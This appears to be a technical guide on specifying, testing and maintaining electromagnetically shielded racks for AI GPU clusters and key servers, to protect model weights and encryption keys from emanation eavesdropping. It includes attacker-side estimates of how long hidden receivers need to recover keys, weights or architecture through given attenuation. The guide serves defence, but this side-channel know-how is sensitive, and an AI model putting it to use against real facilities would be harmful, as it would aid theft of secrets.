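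Coolant conducts electricity, so it can make a rack fail NSA 94-106's requirement of at least 10 megohms between the shield and the building. If the coolant conducts about as well as tap water (0.05 siemens per metre), the liquid in a 150 mm plastic section of this pipe has a resistance of about 1,100 ohms. A rack that passes the isolation test dry could therefore have thousands of times too little resistance once the pipes are filled. The contract should state whether the rack is tested with coolant in the pipes and, if so, what resistance it must have.

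### Power cables and filters

Power filters weaken the signals that would otherwise leave along the cable. Coils resist fast-changing currents, and capacitors divert them into the shield.

The size of the filters depends on the current. For a power P and a voltage V, it is:

- three-phase alternating current (AC): I = P / (√3 × V)
- direct current (DC): I = P / V

A 227-kilowatt rack on a 415-volt three-phase supply, which is common in data centres, draws 227,000 / (1.73 × 415) = 316 amps on each phase. NAVFAC recommends dividing loads above 200 amps among several filters and, where feasible, keeping each filter to 100 amps, because most manufacturers couldn't test filters at higher currents.

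| Rack | Supply | Current in each conductor | 100-amp filters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin, 227 kW | 415 V AC | 316 A | 12 (4 per phase) |
| Vera Rubin, 227 kW | 800 V DC | 284 A | 6 (3 per conductor) |
| Kyber, 600 kW | 800 V DC | 750 A | 16 (8 per conductor) |
| TrendForce's forecast, 1.3 MW | 800 V DC | 1,625 A | 34 (17 per conductor) |

The table leaves out spare capacity and the neutral wire that some AC supplies have. Many data centres provide a second, independent supply in case the first fails, and this would double the number of filters.

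Filters sold for shielded cabinets are much smaller. The largest that Enconnex lists carries 32 amps on each of three phases, or about 23 kilowatts at 415 volts, so a Vera Rubin rack would need ten. Each filter leaks up to 20 milliamps to earth through its capacitors in normal operation, so ten would leak up to 200, which could trip protective breakers and would make a sound safety earth essential. Enconnex guarantees 100 dB of attenuation only from 150 kHz upward, whereas NSA 94-106 starts at 1 kHz. The Enconnex filter also leaves the earth wire unfiltered, so the buyer should ask how that wire connects to the shield where it enters the cabinet.

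A filter may perform worse in service than in the laboratory. In the standard test, the equipment on both sides of the filter has an impedance (resistance to alternating current) of 50 ohms, but real power supplies often have much less. NAVFAC reported early measurements in which installed filters fell 20 to 30 dB short of the required 100 dB between 14 kHz and several megahertz. Voltage regulators and some memory signals operate in that range. A heavy load can also saturate the magnetic cores in the filter's coils, which weakens the filter at low frequencies. In some filters, attenuation drops sharply at a resonance between the usual test frequencies.

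The change from AC to DC adds another complication. *NVIDIA outlines 800 VDC power plan for AI factories* (Tarre, 2026) describes reference designs for moving from AC to mixed systems, and then to 800-volt DC throughout the site. *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (TechNews, 2026) reports TrendForce's finding that the 800-volt equipment is optional for Vera Rubin and expected to be used more widely in the Rubin Ultra generation.

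The operator has to choose between AC and DC supply before ordering filters. DC needs fewer conductors, but NAVFAC warns that magnetic cores behave differently under DC and AC, so testing a filter with one doesn't establish how it performs with the other. If the cabinet that converts AC to DC is outside the shield, the filters must handle 800-volt DC. If it is inside, the filters handle AC, but the shielded space has to be larger and the cooling must also remove the converter's heat.

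The older Navy filter guide that NAVFAC's handbook summarises limits the voltage drop to 1% for AC, half of what the NSA allows. At 227 kilowatts, a 1% drop could still produce up to 2.3 kilowatts of heat in the filters. For DC, the guide's limit is 0.5 volts, and a drop of that size at 284 amps would produce about 140 watts in each conductor.

Filters let through slow changes in the rack's power draw, which show when the machine is busy. Nvidia advertises 20 times more energy storage in the Vera Rubin rack to keep power steady. This storage might smooth out some of these changes, though Nvidia does not present it as a security feature.

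### Fibre, management cables and copper links

Enconnex sells fibre tubes that split in half to fit around cables with connectors already attached. The narrowest has a bore of 0.375 inches (9.5 mm) and provides 100 dB up to 18 GHz. The widest has a bore of 0.62 inches (16 mm) and provides this only up to 9 GHz, so it is unsuitable for an enclosure that must perform to 10 GHz. The glass and plastic in the cables also lower the cut-off frequency, though much less than water does, so the supplier should test the tubes with the cables inside. The buyer should also check that the cables contain no metal armour or strengthening wires.

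Fibre is difficult because the rack needs so many cables. Nvidia lists 32.4 terabytes a second of network bandwidth for a Vera Rubin rack, counting both directions. A link that carries 800 gigabits a second each way accounts for 0.2 terabytes a second, so the rack would need about 162 such links at full bandwidth, or 81 links that are twice as fast. ETS-Lindgren's *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026) includes a single fibre kit with 12 openings. An AI rack might need 14 of those kits, or a purpose-built panel with larger bundles of cable in each tube.

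Management cables carry much less data but are easy to overlook. They connect the small controllers that let administrators restart and monitor servers, along with leak detectors, temperature sensors and door alarms. A converter inside the rack can put digital signals on fibre. For example, Holland Shielding's *Shielded Racks* (2025) lists an optical converter for USB. A simple sensor can use a copper wire with a filter that blocks frequencies above a few kilohertz.

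Filters are poorly suited to fast copper connections because a filter that passes the data can also pass compromising signals at the same frequencies. The signal filters in NAVFAC's handbook handle at most 30,000 pulses a second. ETS-Lindgren sells an optional filter for 10-gigabit Ethernet, but 10-gigabit Ethernet on copper uses frequencies up to about 400 MHz, and voltage-regulator and memory-refresh signals lie well within that band.

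The fast links between the GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack run over copper inside the rack, so they don't need to cross the shield. If a design uses similar copper links between racks, the operator can replace them with fibre or put the connected racks inside one enclosure. Fibre needs a transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. At an assumed 15 watts each, 162 transceivers would add about 2.4 kilowatts of heat inside the shield.

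Gabrielson also advises against putting equipment that handles protected data in the same rack as equipment that does not, because they would share many earths, power cables and data lines. A network switch that connects to a less protected network should therefore be outside the shield, connected to the GPUs only by fibre.

### What manufacturers state

The ETS-Lindgren 5260 is advertised at 100 dB but falls short of NSA 94-106 at most frequencies, according to its datasheet. It provides 90 dB from 30 MHz to 1 GHz, while the NSA requires 100 dB from 100 MHz up. Against magnetic fields, it provides 10 dB at 1 kHz, where the NSA requires 20 dB, and it is 48 dB short at 100 kHz. An operator following the SL5 draft could not claim that this rack, as listed, meets the specification.

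The 5261 provides 80 dB of attenuation up to 5 GHz, then 70 dB at 7 GHz and 60 dB at 10 GHz. Small gaps, or vents close to their cut-off frequency, would produce a decline like this. The 5261 datasheet gives no figure for magnetic attenuation. ETS-Lindgren sells this model only in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to its product page for the 5261-1.

ETS-Lindgren's *Red Edge EMP Enclosure* describes a bolt-together system, 13 to 48 rack units high, that provides at least 80 dB of attenuation up to 10 GHz. It is the only one of the three that supports liquid cooling. ETS-Lindgren designed it mainly to keep electromagnetic pulses out, but offers special power and data filters for buyers worried about interception.

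Spectrum Control's *EMSEC Cabinets* lists at least 60 dB of attenuation up to 1 GHz as standard, and at least 100 dB up to 18 GHz on request. It gives the lower end of the standard range as 1 MHz in one place and 100 MHz in another. The standard range doesn't cover the GPU signals at 2.565 and 5 GHz, so an AI operator would need the custom version or more test data.

Holland Shielding offers more than 120 dB of attenuation in its better rack but gives no frequency. It says its basic rack weakens an incoming attack by a factor of up to 10,000, which means 40 dB if the number refers to power and 80 dB if it refers to field strength. Kform's *Rogue RF Shielded Rack* lists NSA 94-106 among the standards Kform designs for, but gives no attenuation figures.

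| Product | Stated attenuation | Power supply | Cooling | Heat limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS-Lindgren 5260 | 90 dB at 1 GHz, 100 dB at 10 GHz | 120 V, 30 A | Vents, optional fans | Not stated |
| ETS-Lindgren 5261 | 80 dB to 5 GHz, 60 dB at 10 GHz | Two 16 A filters | Vents and four fans | Not stated |
| ETS-Lindgren Red Edge | At least 80 dB to 10 GHz | Filters included, rating not stated | Passive, fans or liquid | Not stated |
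| Spectrum Control, standard | At least 60 dB to 1 GHz | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Spectrum Control, on request | At least 100 dB to 18 GHz | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Enconnex DefenseShield | 85 dB at 2.45 and 5.3 GHz | Two 20 A supplies as standard | Vents and ten fans | 10 kW |
| Holland Shielding, level 2 | Over 120 dB, frequency not stated | Filters optional | Vents optional | Not stated |
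| Kform Rogue | No figure | To order | Fans, in-row or rear-door cooling | Not stated |

None of these products has a published heat rating high enough for a modern AI rack. Enconnex's 10-kilowatt rating is about 4% of the heat from a Vera Rubin rack and less than half the heat from one eight-GPU Rubin server. Power supplies also limit these racks. The 5260's 120-volt, 30-amp supply provides 3.6 kilowatts, so the rack as listed could not run one such server.

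Weight is another obstacle. Hashrate Index puts a Vera Rubin rack at about 4,000 pounds (1,800 kg), while the 5260 can hold 3,000 pounds and the Enconnex cabinet 1,500. Nvidia's design is also a complete rack with its own liquid-cooled power bar, whereas the catalogue products mostly provide a standard 19-inch frame for separate servers. A builder would have to put a shield around the whole Nvidia rack, which would stand on the floor or on a reinforced base.

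Protecting a Vera Rubin rack therefore means ordering a custom enclosure. The Red Edge system may be a useful starting point because it already allows for liquid cooling. However, its maker would have to show that the attenuation holds with 59 mm coolant pipes and 316 amps of filtered power. Catalogue racks are more realistic for small machines, such as a server that stores encryption keys and uses a kilowatt or less.

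### Prices

Manufacturers rarely publish prices for shielded racks, and none of those compared here lists a price for a liquid-cooled AI rack. Two price quotes given to Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US research centre, give a rough idea of what smaller enclosures cost.

| Supplier | Enclosure | Attenuation | Price in October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partners in Shielding | Welded aluminium cabinet, 36 × 36 × 60 inches | Tested up to 100 dB at 3 GHz | $28,980 |
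| DVTEST | Double-walled box, 32 inches on each side inside | 100 dB | $22,160 |

The price in Global Partners in Shielding's *Aluminum EMI Cabinet* (2020) includes two vents with fans and a test report, but filters and cable panels cost extra. The DVTEST price includes a fan, shelves, a cart and a panel with power and data connections. In *Quote for RF Shielded Enclosure*, Lipper (2020) told the laboratory that a single-walled version with 80 dB of attenuation would cost about $4,000 less, so the last 20 dB added roughly 22% to the price.

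That premium may not apply to an AI rack, because every filter, vent and pipe insert would also have to reach the higher figure. Both enclosures are also smaller than a full-height rack, and neither has liquid cooling or high-current filters, so a custom enclosure for an AI rack will probably cost considerably more than either. Operators should ask suppliers to price the design work separately from each additional unit, because one design can serve many identical racks.

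## Test the rack and keep it performing

A leaking door seal looks much like a working one, so an operator has to measure a shielded rack's attenuation to know how much it provides. The buyer uses the acceptance test to decide whether to pay. Later tests detect damage from door use, technicians' work and new cables.

### The acceptance test

ASTM (2021), which publishes engineering test methods, describes the basic procedure in its standard E1851:

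1. The tester sets a transmitting and a receiving antenna a fixed distance apart, with no shield between them, and records the signal. This is the reference reading.
2. The tester puts the shield between the antennas, keeps the distance, frequency and power the same, and records the signal again.
3. The difference between the two readings, in decibels, is the attenuation.

Suppose the receiver shows −20 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) in the open and −112 dBm through a door seam. The attenuation at that seam is 92 dB, which fails a 100 dB requirement.

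NSA 94-106 fixes the antenna positions and the frequencies.

| Test | Antenna positions | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | Directly opposite each other, 61 cm apart plus the thickness of the wall | 1, 10 and 100 kHz, 1 MHz |
| Electric field | The same | 1, 10 and 100 kHz, 1 and 10 MHz |
| Plane wave | Transmitter at least 6 m from the enclosure where practical, receiver at least 5.1 cm from the wall | 100 and 400 MHz, 1 and 10 GHz |

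The tester has to probe around the whole door frame, the air ducts and the filters, and at every joint or penetration within reach. At each point, they turn the antennas until the signal is strongest.

The NSA prefers the transmitter inside and the receiver outside, which imitates eavesdropping. NAVFAC points out that IEEE 299 reverses the two. For a rack, the NSA's preference conflicts with its own plane-wave test distance, because a transmitter inside a rack can't be 6 metres from the rack's wall. The contract could require plane-wave readings with the transmitter outside, then a second set with a small transmitter inside, powered by a battery so that no power cable has to pass through the shield.

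USACE's withdrawn guide includes a grid of test points that a rack buyer can adapt. A rack with two full-height doors and two large vents would have 46 points: eight on each door, five on each vent, and one on each edge and corner. Testing every point at all 13 of the NSA's combinations of field and frequency would take about 600 readings, plus more for pipes, fibre tubes and filters. The tester should check the underside and sides before installation, because they are out of reach once the loaded rack is in a row.

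### The equipment needed to prove 100 dB

A test can't measure more attenuation than its *dynamic range*, the span between the reference reading and the weakest signal the receiver can distinguish from noise. If that span is 85 dB, a perfect rack and an 85 dB rack give the same result. USACE therefore requires the test report to state the dynamic range at every frequency and test point.

The transmitter power needed, in decibels, is:

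power = receiver noise + margin + attenuation + distance loss − antenna gain

Take a test at 1 GHz with the transmitter 6 metres outside the rack and a small antenna just inside. The loss over that distance is 48 dB. Assume the transmitting antenna provides 10 dB of gain and the small one none. A typical spectrum analyser set to a bandwidth of 10 Hz, meaning it listens to a slice of spectrum only 10 Hz wide, has a noise level of about −144 dBm. USACE asks for 10 dB of margin in filter tests, and the same margin is sensible here:

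−144 + 10 + 100 + 48 − 10 = 4 dBm, or about 2.5 milliwatts

The receiver must then detect a signal of −134 dBm. A wider bandwidth lets in more noise, and the distance loss rises by 20 dB at 10 GHz, so the power needed can be much higher.

| Frequency | Receiver bandwidth | Transmitter power to show 100 dB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GHz | 10 Hz | 2.5 milliwatts |
| 1 GHz | 1 kHz | 0.25 watts |
| 10 GHz | 10 Hz | 0.25 watts |
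| 10 GHz | 1 kHz | 25 watts |

The narrow setting saves power but makes the test slower and harder to set up. At 10 GHz, the transmitter and receiver frequencies have to match to within about one part in a billion, so the two devices usually need a shared clock.

The test equipment can also leak. If the receiver's cable picks up the transmission directly, the reading isn't a valid measure of the rack's shielding. The tester can check for this by replacing the receiving antenna with a shielded dummy load. If the equipment isn't leaking, the signal should disappear.

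### Why a cabinet is harder to test than a room

The loop antenna that IEEE 299 specifies for magnetic tests is 0.3 metres across and has to be 0.3 metres from the wall. In a rack 0.6 metres wide, that puts it in the middle, where the servers go. The metal around the antenna also changes how it performs, so the reference reading from open space no longer applies exactly. A smaller antenna fits more easily but picks up less signal. In Compliance's *Characterizing Small Shielded Enclosures* points out that it then needs an amplifier, which also has to fit inside and have power.

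Resonance is a further problem, as it is in the gap between nested shields. At certain frequencies, reflections inside the rack reinforce one another. Tesche, Giri and Nyffeler (2019), in *On the Behavior and Measurement of Electromagnetic Fields within an Enclosure*, give the lowest of these frequencies in megahertz as:

f₀ = 150 × √(1/L₁² + 1/L₂²)

L₁ and L₂ are the two longest dimensions in metres. For an empty rack 2 metres tall and 1.2 metres deep, f₀ is about 146 MHz. Above that frequency, the resonances get closer together, and the field inside becomes very strong in some places and almost zero in others.

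Tesche and colleagues cite calculations for a metal room 5 metres long with a slot in one wall. Between 400 and 500 MHz, the attenuation at a point inside varied by as much as 70 dB. In a box 2 metres long, a similar pattern would appear at roughly 1 to 1.25 GHz, close to one of the NSA's test frequencies. Servers absorb some of the energy, so the variation in a full rack is probably smaller, but a single reading could still be tens of decibels too high or too low.

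Someone who wants a rack to pass could choose a favourable frequency or antenna position. The buyer can prevent this by requiring the tester to step through a band around each test frequency, move the inner antenna, and record the lowest attenuation. The contract should also specify how to take the reference reading. Below 1 GHz, testers following IEEE 299 take some reference readings at the strongest point near the enclosure, where reflections add to the signal. Tesche and colleagues estimate that this overstates the attenuation by roughly 6 dB.

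### How IEEE 299.1 handles small enclosures

IEEE (2014) published IEEE 299.1 because IEEE 299, the test method for rooms, doesn't work well on small enclosures. The editor of the draft standard warned in *New Test Methods to Determine the Shielding Effectiveness of Small Enclosures* (In Compliance) that some manufacturers applied IEEE 299 to them anyway and published misleading figures.

Part I of the standard covers enclosures of 0.75 to 2 metres and uses a room whose walls absorb radio waves. Part II covers smaller boxes that are still large compared with the wavelength, and uses a *reverberation chamber*, a metal room that does the opposite. Rotating metal paddles keep changing the pattern of reflections, so the box receives waves from many directions in turn. One antenna measures the power in the chamber and another, usually a short rod on the wall of the box, measures the power inside.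 The tester averages many readings, so the result depends less on where the antennas are:

attenuation in dB = 10 log₁₀(average power in the chamber / average power in the box)

In *On the Shielding Effectiveness Calculation of Enclosures Through Measurements in Reverberation Chambers*, Gifuni, Perna and colleagues show that averaging hides the low-frequency resonances at which the field inside the box is strongest. They recommend comparing the highest power readings instead, which gives a more conservative figure. An eavesdropper can choose the frequency at which a rack leaks most, so a buyer should ask for both the averaged and the peak figures.

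Gifuni and colleagues apply their method starting at the frequency where the box has 60 resonances, about 530 MHz for the empty rack described above. A reverberation chamber therefore can't replace the NSA's tests at 400 MHz and below. The chamber test also gives one figure for the whole box, without showing where the leak is.

A rack slightly under 2 metres tall comes under Part I. For a taller one, the buyer and supplier can still agree to use either method. The contract should name both the method and the edition. IEEE made IEEE 299.1 inactive in March 2024 because it had gone ten years without revision, and IEEE 299 is inactive for the same reason. IEEE's *Standard Method for Measuring the Shielding Effectiveness of Enclosures and Boxes* lists a revision of 299.1 as an active project, though *In Compliance* describes the work as struggling.

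### Testing the filters

The supplier runs each power filter at full load for ten hours, then checks it against the NSA's limits of a 25°C temperature rise and a 2% voltage drop (8.3 volts on a 415-volt supply). The supplier measures the voltage drop at both half and full current.

The supplier also measures insertion loss, using the US military method MIL-STD-220A. USACE warns that this family of tests requires measurements under load only from 100 kHz to 20 MHz, whereas the NSA's requirement for power filters starts at 1 kHz. Filters tested under load at lower frequencies usually weigh two to three times as much. A buyer who needs the NSA's full range should check that the filter's data sheet mentions "extended range buffer networks", the extra test circuits that make the lower-frequency measurements possible.

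USACE has the supplier measure insertion loss at 20%, 50% and 100% of full current, to catch filters that attenuate less under load. For protection against eavesdropping, the test signal should travel from the equipment side of the filter towards the power supply.

Large racks need several filters in parallel, and USACE requires the current through each to be within 5% of the average. A Vera Rubin rack with four filters on each phase draws about 79 amps through each filter, so every reading should be between 75 and 83 amps. If one filter carries much more than its share, it may overheat even if the total is within the limit.

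### What to demand instead of a sample test

NSA 94-106 allows a sample test when the contract requires no on-site erection. That test can show that the design works, but it can't detect a door that went out of alignment during delivery or a coolant pipe that a contractor joined badly to the shield.

A buyer should instead require a test of each delivered rack in its final position, with its actual filters, fibres and vents installed and coolant in its pipes. NAVFAC likewise runs the final test of a welded room only after all penetrations are complete. The servers leave little space for an antenna, so the buyer could reserve a few rack units for a small test transmitter.

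Testing every rack in full would be expensive. A buyer of 200 racks could instead take the full 600 readings on a complete prototype, then test each delivered rack only around its doors and penetrations, at a few frequencies. Any rack whose readings differ from the prototype's by more than an agreed amount would need the full test. For complex projects, NAVFAC recommends building a trial module first to practise the welding, penetrations and tests.

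The contract should also specify who does the testing and what the report contains. NAVFAC calls for an independent tester with recent experience and equipment calibrated within the past 12 months. USACE requires the report to include failed results as well as the passes that follow repairs. Repeated failures at the same joint suggest a weak design, and readers would miss that pattern if the report listed only the final passes.

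### Wear, damage and later changes

Much of the wear happens at the doors. Dirt and oxide build up on the contacts, the metal fingers bend or break, and the gaskets flatten. NAVFAC's closure test for doors checks only for mechanical damage after 5,000 cycles. USACE calls for 100,000 cycles, with the door's attenuation measured before and after, which is more useful to a buyer. USACE also requires a counter on each door, so staff can schedule maintenance by the number of openings.

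Later changes to the rack can harm its shielding more than wear does. A technician might drill a hole for a bracket or push a sensor wire through a honeycomb vent. The wire picks up signals inside the rack and radiates them outside, so it can defeat a vent that otherwise works. USACE prohibits metal conductors in vents and requires written permission for any penetration that isn't on the drawings.

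The table gives the likely signs of each fault.

| Fault | How it shows itself | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty or oxidised door contacts | Attenuation falls along much of the door's edge and recovers after cleaning | Clean the contacts as the maker instructs, and never paint them |
| Broken fingers or a flattened gasket | A leak at one spot on the edge, often with visible damage | Replace the part from stock |
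| Sagging door | An uneven gap, or a latch that has become stiff | Adjust the hinges and test the whole edge |
| New hole or loose panel | A leak where the last test found none, usually worst at high frequencies | Close the hole with metal that makes contact all round |
| Metal cable through a vent or fibre tube | A leak over a wide range of frequencies that follows the cable | Remove the cable, or replace it with fibre |
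| Failing power filter | A hot case, or a stronger signal on the supply cable | Replace the filter |
| Door open or not fully latched | A large loss at most frequencies | Stop the protected model until the door is shut |

A hand-held leak detector can find many of these faults quickly. An oscillator drives a current through the rack's metal skin at about 100 kHz, and a technician moves a small probe along the seams. USACE specifies a probe that can locate a leak to within 6 millimetres, and requires a repair wherever the reading jumps by more than 10 dB. The detector doesn't measure attenuation at gigahertz frequencies, so a rack that passes this check still needs occasional tests with antennas.

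### When to retest

NSA 94-106 requires a maintenance schedule from the supplier but doesn't set an interval for retesting. NAVFAC's guide for welded enclosures and USACE's withdrawn guide don't set one either. An operator that never retests can't enforce the supplier's five-year promise of performance.

The Army research on knife-edge doors found losses of up to 15 dB in four months, or nearly 4 dB a month. At that rate, a rack that passed its acceptance test with 10 dB to spare could use up that margin in less than three months. This is a worst case, and it comes from room doors, so a rack may well last longer. An operator could test the doors every two months at first, then lengthen the interval if the readings hold steady.

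Staff should test the rack straight away after replacing a gasket, adding a cable or pipe, moving the rack, or removing a panel for a repair. After an ordinary service visit, a short check around the door is enough. Staff can take readings at marked points outside the rack, with the test transmitter switched on inside, and compare them with the readings from the acceptance test. The transmitter should have a manual switch and no connection to the servers, because malicious software could otherwise use it to send data out. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices from Red Zones, so an operator following it would need a written exception for the transmitter.

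The interval between checks also limits how long a leak can go unnoticed. If a damaged door reduced a 100 dB rack to 40 dB, the attacker in the earlier example would need 35 days of recording, and a monthly check would find the fault in time. An attacker with 20 dB more gain would need only eight hours, so the door switch should also report an unlatched door immediately.

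## Decide which systems get a shielded rack

An operator can decide one machine at a time whether to use a shielded rack, and will rule out most machines before asking for a price.

1. Name the secret, its size in bits, and every machine that holds it unencrypted.
2. Name the most capable adversary worth defending against.
3. Find the nearest place where that adversary could put a receiver, and estimate how long it could stay there.
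4. List the other routes to the same secret. If one is easier than radio, close it first.
5. Calculate the *attenuation shortfall*: the attenuation the secret needs, minus what distance, walls and existing shields provide.
6. Close the shortfall with the cheapest layer that will do it.

Other protections may cost less than a shielded rack. Moving the machine, changing an encryption key more often or searching the room more often can each protect as well as about 20 dB of shielding. *MIL-HDBK-232A* puts the decision to shield a facility last, after a study of the equipment, the other methods, the building and the threat.

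Private operators have to do this work themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation found that AI laboratories must either treat their halls as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls. Laboratories that improvise should at least write down their decisions, so that staff can revisit them when an assumption turns out to be wrong.

### Why small secrets come first

The minimum trace count that de Chérisey and colleagues proved also limits how fast a whole secret can leak. Each sample in a recording carries at most ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits about the secret. At an SNR of −40 dB and *Kraken*'s 4 million samples a second, the limit is about 290 bits a second. A perfect attacker would need about one second to get a 256-bit key and about 1,800 years for a trillion 16-bit weights.

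Size alone doesn't make the weights safe from a state. A receiver that covered 250 times as much of the radio spectrum, with an equally strong signal throughout, could cut the 1,800 years to seven. Even with such a receiver, the leak rate is proportional to the signal's power when the signal is far below the noise, so a secret one tenth the size needs 10 dB more attenuation to last as long. A LoRA adapter of 8.4 million bits therefore needs 63 dB more than the trillion-weight model, and a key needs 108 dB more.

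A partial key is also useful to an attacker, because someone who has recovered 216 of its 256 bits can try the remaining trillion or so combinations on a computer. But a model with some layers missing would not run, even if the attacker had most of its weights.

Other protections depend on size too. IAPS calls model weights uniquely defensible because nobody can memorise terabytes of data and moving that much covertly is hard. The SL5 draft's limit on data leaving a Weight Enclave also relies on the weights being large, and Thiergart and colleagues say an operator needs other controls if the model is not much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Such a limit doesn't protect keys, because they are so small that letting out 5% of a 2-terabyte model each year would leave room for about three billion of them.

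A server that stores keys may need a shielded rack before the GPUs do. At the fourth of their five levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name key servers, training clusters and secure meeting rooms as candidates for shielded spaces or racks.

But the GPUs may hold keys too. Under the SL5 draft, model data would stay encrypted until it is inside the AI chip, and each chip would have its own protected key store. This would keep the keys away from the rest of the server but put a small secret in every GPU rack. AES, the standard encryption method, works on 16 bytes at a time, so decrypting a 2-terabyte model under one key uses that key 125 billion times.

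An operator can limit the damage by keeping the master key on a separate server and re-encrypting the model for each load, so that a key stolen from a GPU decrypts only one transfer. Replacing a key every week instead of every three years also cuts the attacker's recording time by a factor of 156, or 22 dB. An old key will still decrypt any file the attacker copied while that key was in use.

### Rack, room or building

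The three sizes of enclosure can all reach similar attenuation, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Rack | Room | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest for a few machines, but every rack adds its own doors, vents and filters | One shell for many racks | Highest, and it also covers space that needs no protection |
| Cooling | Air and coolant cross the shield at every rack | Air and coolant cross once, in larger ducts and pipes | The cooling plant can stand inside the shield |
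| Service access | An open door exposes the machine | Staff can work with the shield closed | Staff work normally |
| Receiver hidden in the room | Weakens the signal while the door is shut | No protection | No protection |
| Retrofit | Easy for small machines, hard for liquid-cooled ones | Needs floor space and a strong floor | Hard, and usually less effective |

*MIL-HDBK-232A* reports 100 dB or more for new shielding and about 60 dB for retrofits, but these figures are for whole facilities. A factory-built rack can reach 100 dB even in an old building, because the rack's shield is new.

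For a large cluster, one shielded room needs far fewer openings than a separate enclosure for each rack. Eight Vera Rubin racks in separate enclosures would have 16 full-height doors, 16 coolant pipes and, at full network bandwidth, about 1,300 fibre links passing through the shielding. In one shielded room, the links between racks would stay inside. If the room held a Weight Enclave, only a few fibres would have to cross its wall, because of the limit on outgoing data. The number of power filters would fall much less, because it depends mainly on the total current.

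A shielded room is also easier to service than a shielded rack. The SL5 draft already requires every Red Zone to have an entrance with two interlocking doors. The interlock keeps one door shut at all times, so if both are shielded, a technician can replace a tray without exposing anything to the outside. With a shielded rack, the same repair requires either stopping the model or exposing 72 GPUs.

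A rack is better for one or two small machines that people rarely touch. According to the handbook, enclosing a single device may be impractical if operators need its controls, but a key server has hardly any controls. A rack can also be moved to a new site when a lease ends.

Only a shielded rack helps against a receiver inside the room, so if the main worry is people who enter the room, better shielding in the building will not help.

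### Whether a shielded site also needs shielded racks

The SL5 draft calls for both a shielded perimeter and shielded racks inside it. The general reason for such overlap, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, is that several independent controls make security substantially stronger.

The benefit of the rack's shield depends on whether its faults are independent of the room's. Suppose the room's shield is defective 2% of the time, or 175 hours a year, and the rack's shield 5% of the time. If the faults are unrelated, both are defective for about nine hours a year. If the rack's shield is defective during a fifth of the hours when the room's is, both are defective for 35 hours. These figures are invented, but shared causes are plausible. One contractor might fit both sets of gaskets, one tester might use the same faulty antenna on both shields, or a repair might require both doors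 to be open.

The SL5 draft's network rules address this problem by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites. The draft has no equivalent rule for shields. An operator that wants two independent layers of shielding should buy them from different makers and have different people test them.

Insiders with hidden receivers are a stronger reason to use shielded racks. The SL5 draft guards against them by requiring two authorised people in a Red Zone at all times and a continuous escort for visitors. Someone who can get around those rules might also be able to open a rack, but opening it sets off a door switch, whereas a recorder that only listens would not set off an alarm. The radio sensors that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for finding hidden transmitters could also miss it. A rack is therefore worth considering wherever people work near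 machines that hold secrets they are not allowed to know.

The argument that states may have secret attack methods is harder to weigh, because that possibility would justify any amount of shielding, and any amount of spending on networks and vetting. Receivers have little room for improvement, so most of the uncertainty is about how attackers analyse the signals they receive. An operator can add a fixed margin for this uncertainty, such as 20 dB, to the attenuation budget and add no further shielding for unknown attacks.

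Long lead times are a reason to prepare early, but not necessarily to buy racks early. An enclosure made for a 227-kilowatt rack will probably not suit a 600-kilowatt one, but a shielded room can outlast several generations of hardware. While a building is under construction, the operator can cheaply provide extra floor strength, pipe openings and space for filters.

The money for a shielded rack could instead fund other security measures. One is better protection for checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training so that a run can recover from a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that these copies are portable and that existing standards do not protect them well enough. The money could also fund the one-way links and mathematically verified components in RAND's design for secure inference centres.

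The following break-even calculation assumes that an enclosure costs $200,000 for a GPU rack and $50,000 for a key server, and that the model is worth $1 billion to its owner.

| Purchase | Cost | Reduction in the chance of theft that would pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosures for 100 GPU racks | $20 million | 2 percentage points |
| Enclosure for one key server | $50,000 | 0.005 percentage points |

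If intercepting GPU signals had a 1% chance of succeeding over the model's life, even perfect enclosures around the GPUs would not pay for themselves. If the 1% risk came from the key server instead, an enclosure for that server would be worth 200 times its price. But the owner's valuation may be too low. IAPS notes that companies tend to underinvest because they do not bear the full cost of a breach, which includes harm to national security and competitors. If the total harm were $10 billion, the GPU enclosures would pay for themselves by reducing the risk by only 0.2 percentage points.

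Shielding can also give false assurance. Staff may relax other precautions around a rack with a 100 dB label, even after its gasket has worn out. Regular tests and a door switch that stops the model reduce this danger, but the budget should include their cost from the start.

Because measurements on complete AI racks are lacking, nobody can show whether the racks leak anything useful at a distance. A leakage test on the operator's own machines would cost far less than 100 custom enclosures, so it should come before the order.

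Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether the benefits of the strictest security measures justified the costs in a particular organisation. Experts on both sides did not generally dispute that the measures were needed or that their costs were high. On the present evidence, the case for a rack inside a shielded room is good for key servers but weak for GPUs, unless people without access to the model regularly work beside them.

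### Full NSA 94-106 or a reduced specification

MIRI notes that full attenuation is hard to achieve around AI racks, and that cheaper enclosures may be enough where some leakage is tolerable. Whether leakage is tolerable depends on the secret being protected.

Suppose someone hides a receiver 1 metre from a GPU rack, and staff search the room every month. The attacker gets 50 usable recordings a second, one for each pass through the model. If it takes 300,000 recordings to detect a weight's influence without shielding, as in *Kraken*, a month of recording could compensate for 26 dB of shielding. Adding 20 dB to allow for better attack methods gives a requirement of 46 dB. An 80 dB rack would exceed that by 34 dB, though the machine's own noise might reduce this margin.

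The architecture is much harder to hide. ModelSpy recovered most of a network's layer settings from one recording at 5 metres, and the signal is 14 dB stronger at 1 metre. With the same 20 dB allowance, the attacker could average enough recordings to read the architecture in about 13 minutes through an 80 dB rack and about 22 hours through a 100 dB rack, so neither rack would protect it until the next monthly search.

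These estimates favour the attacker because they leave out the difficulty of aligning very faint recordings and separating one GPU from its neighbours. Still, they suggest that 80 dB is a sensible requirement for GPU racks inside a shielded room. The weights probably don't need another 20 dB, and it would protect the architecture only briefly, so keeping receivers out of the room is a better way to protect the architecture.

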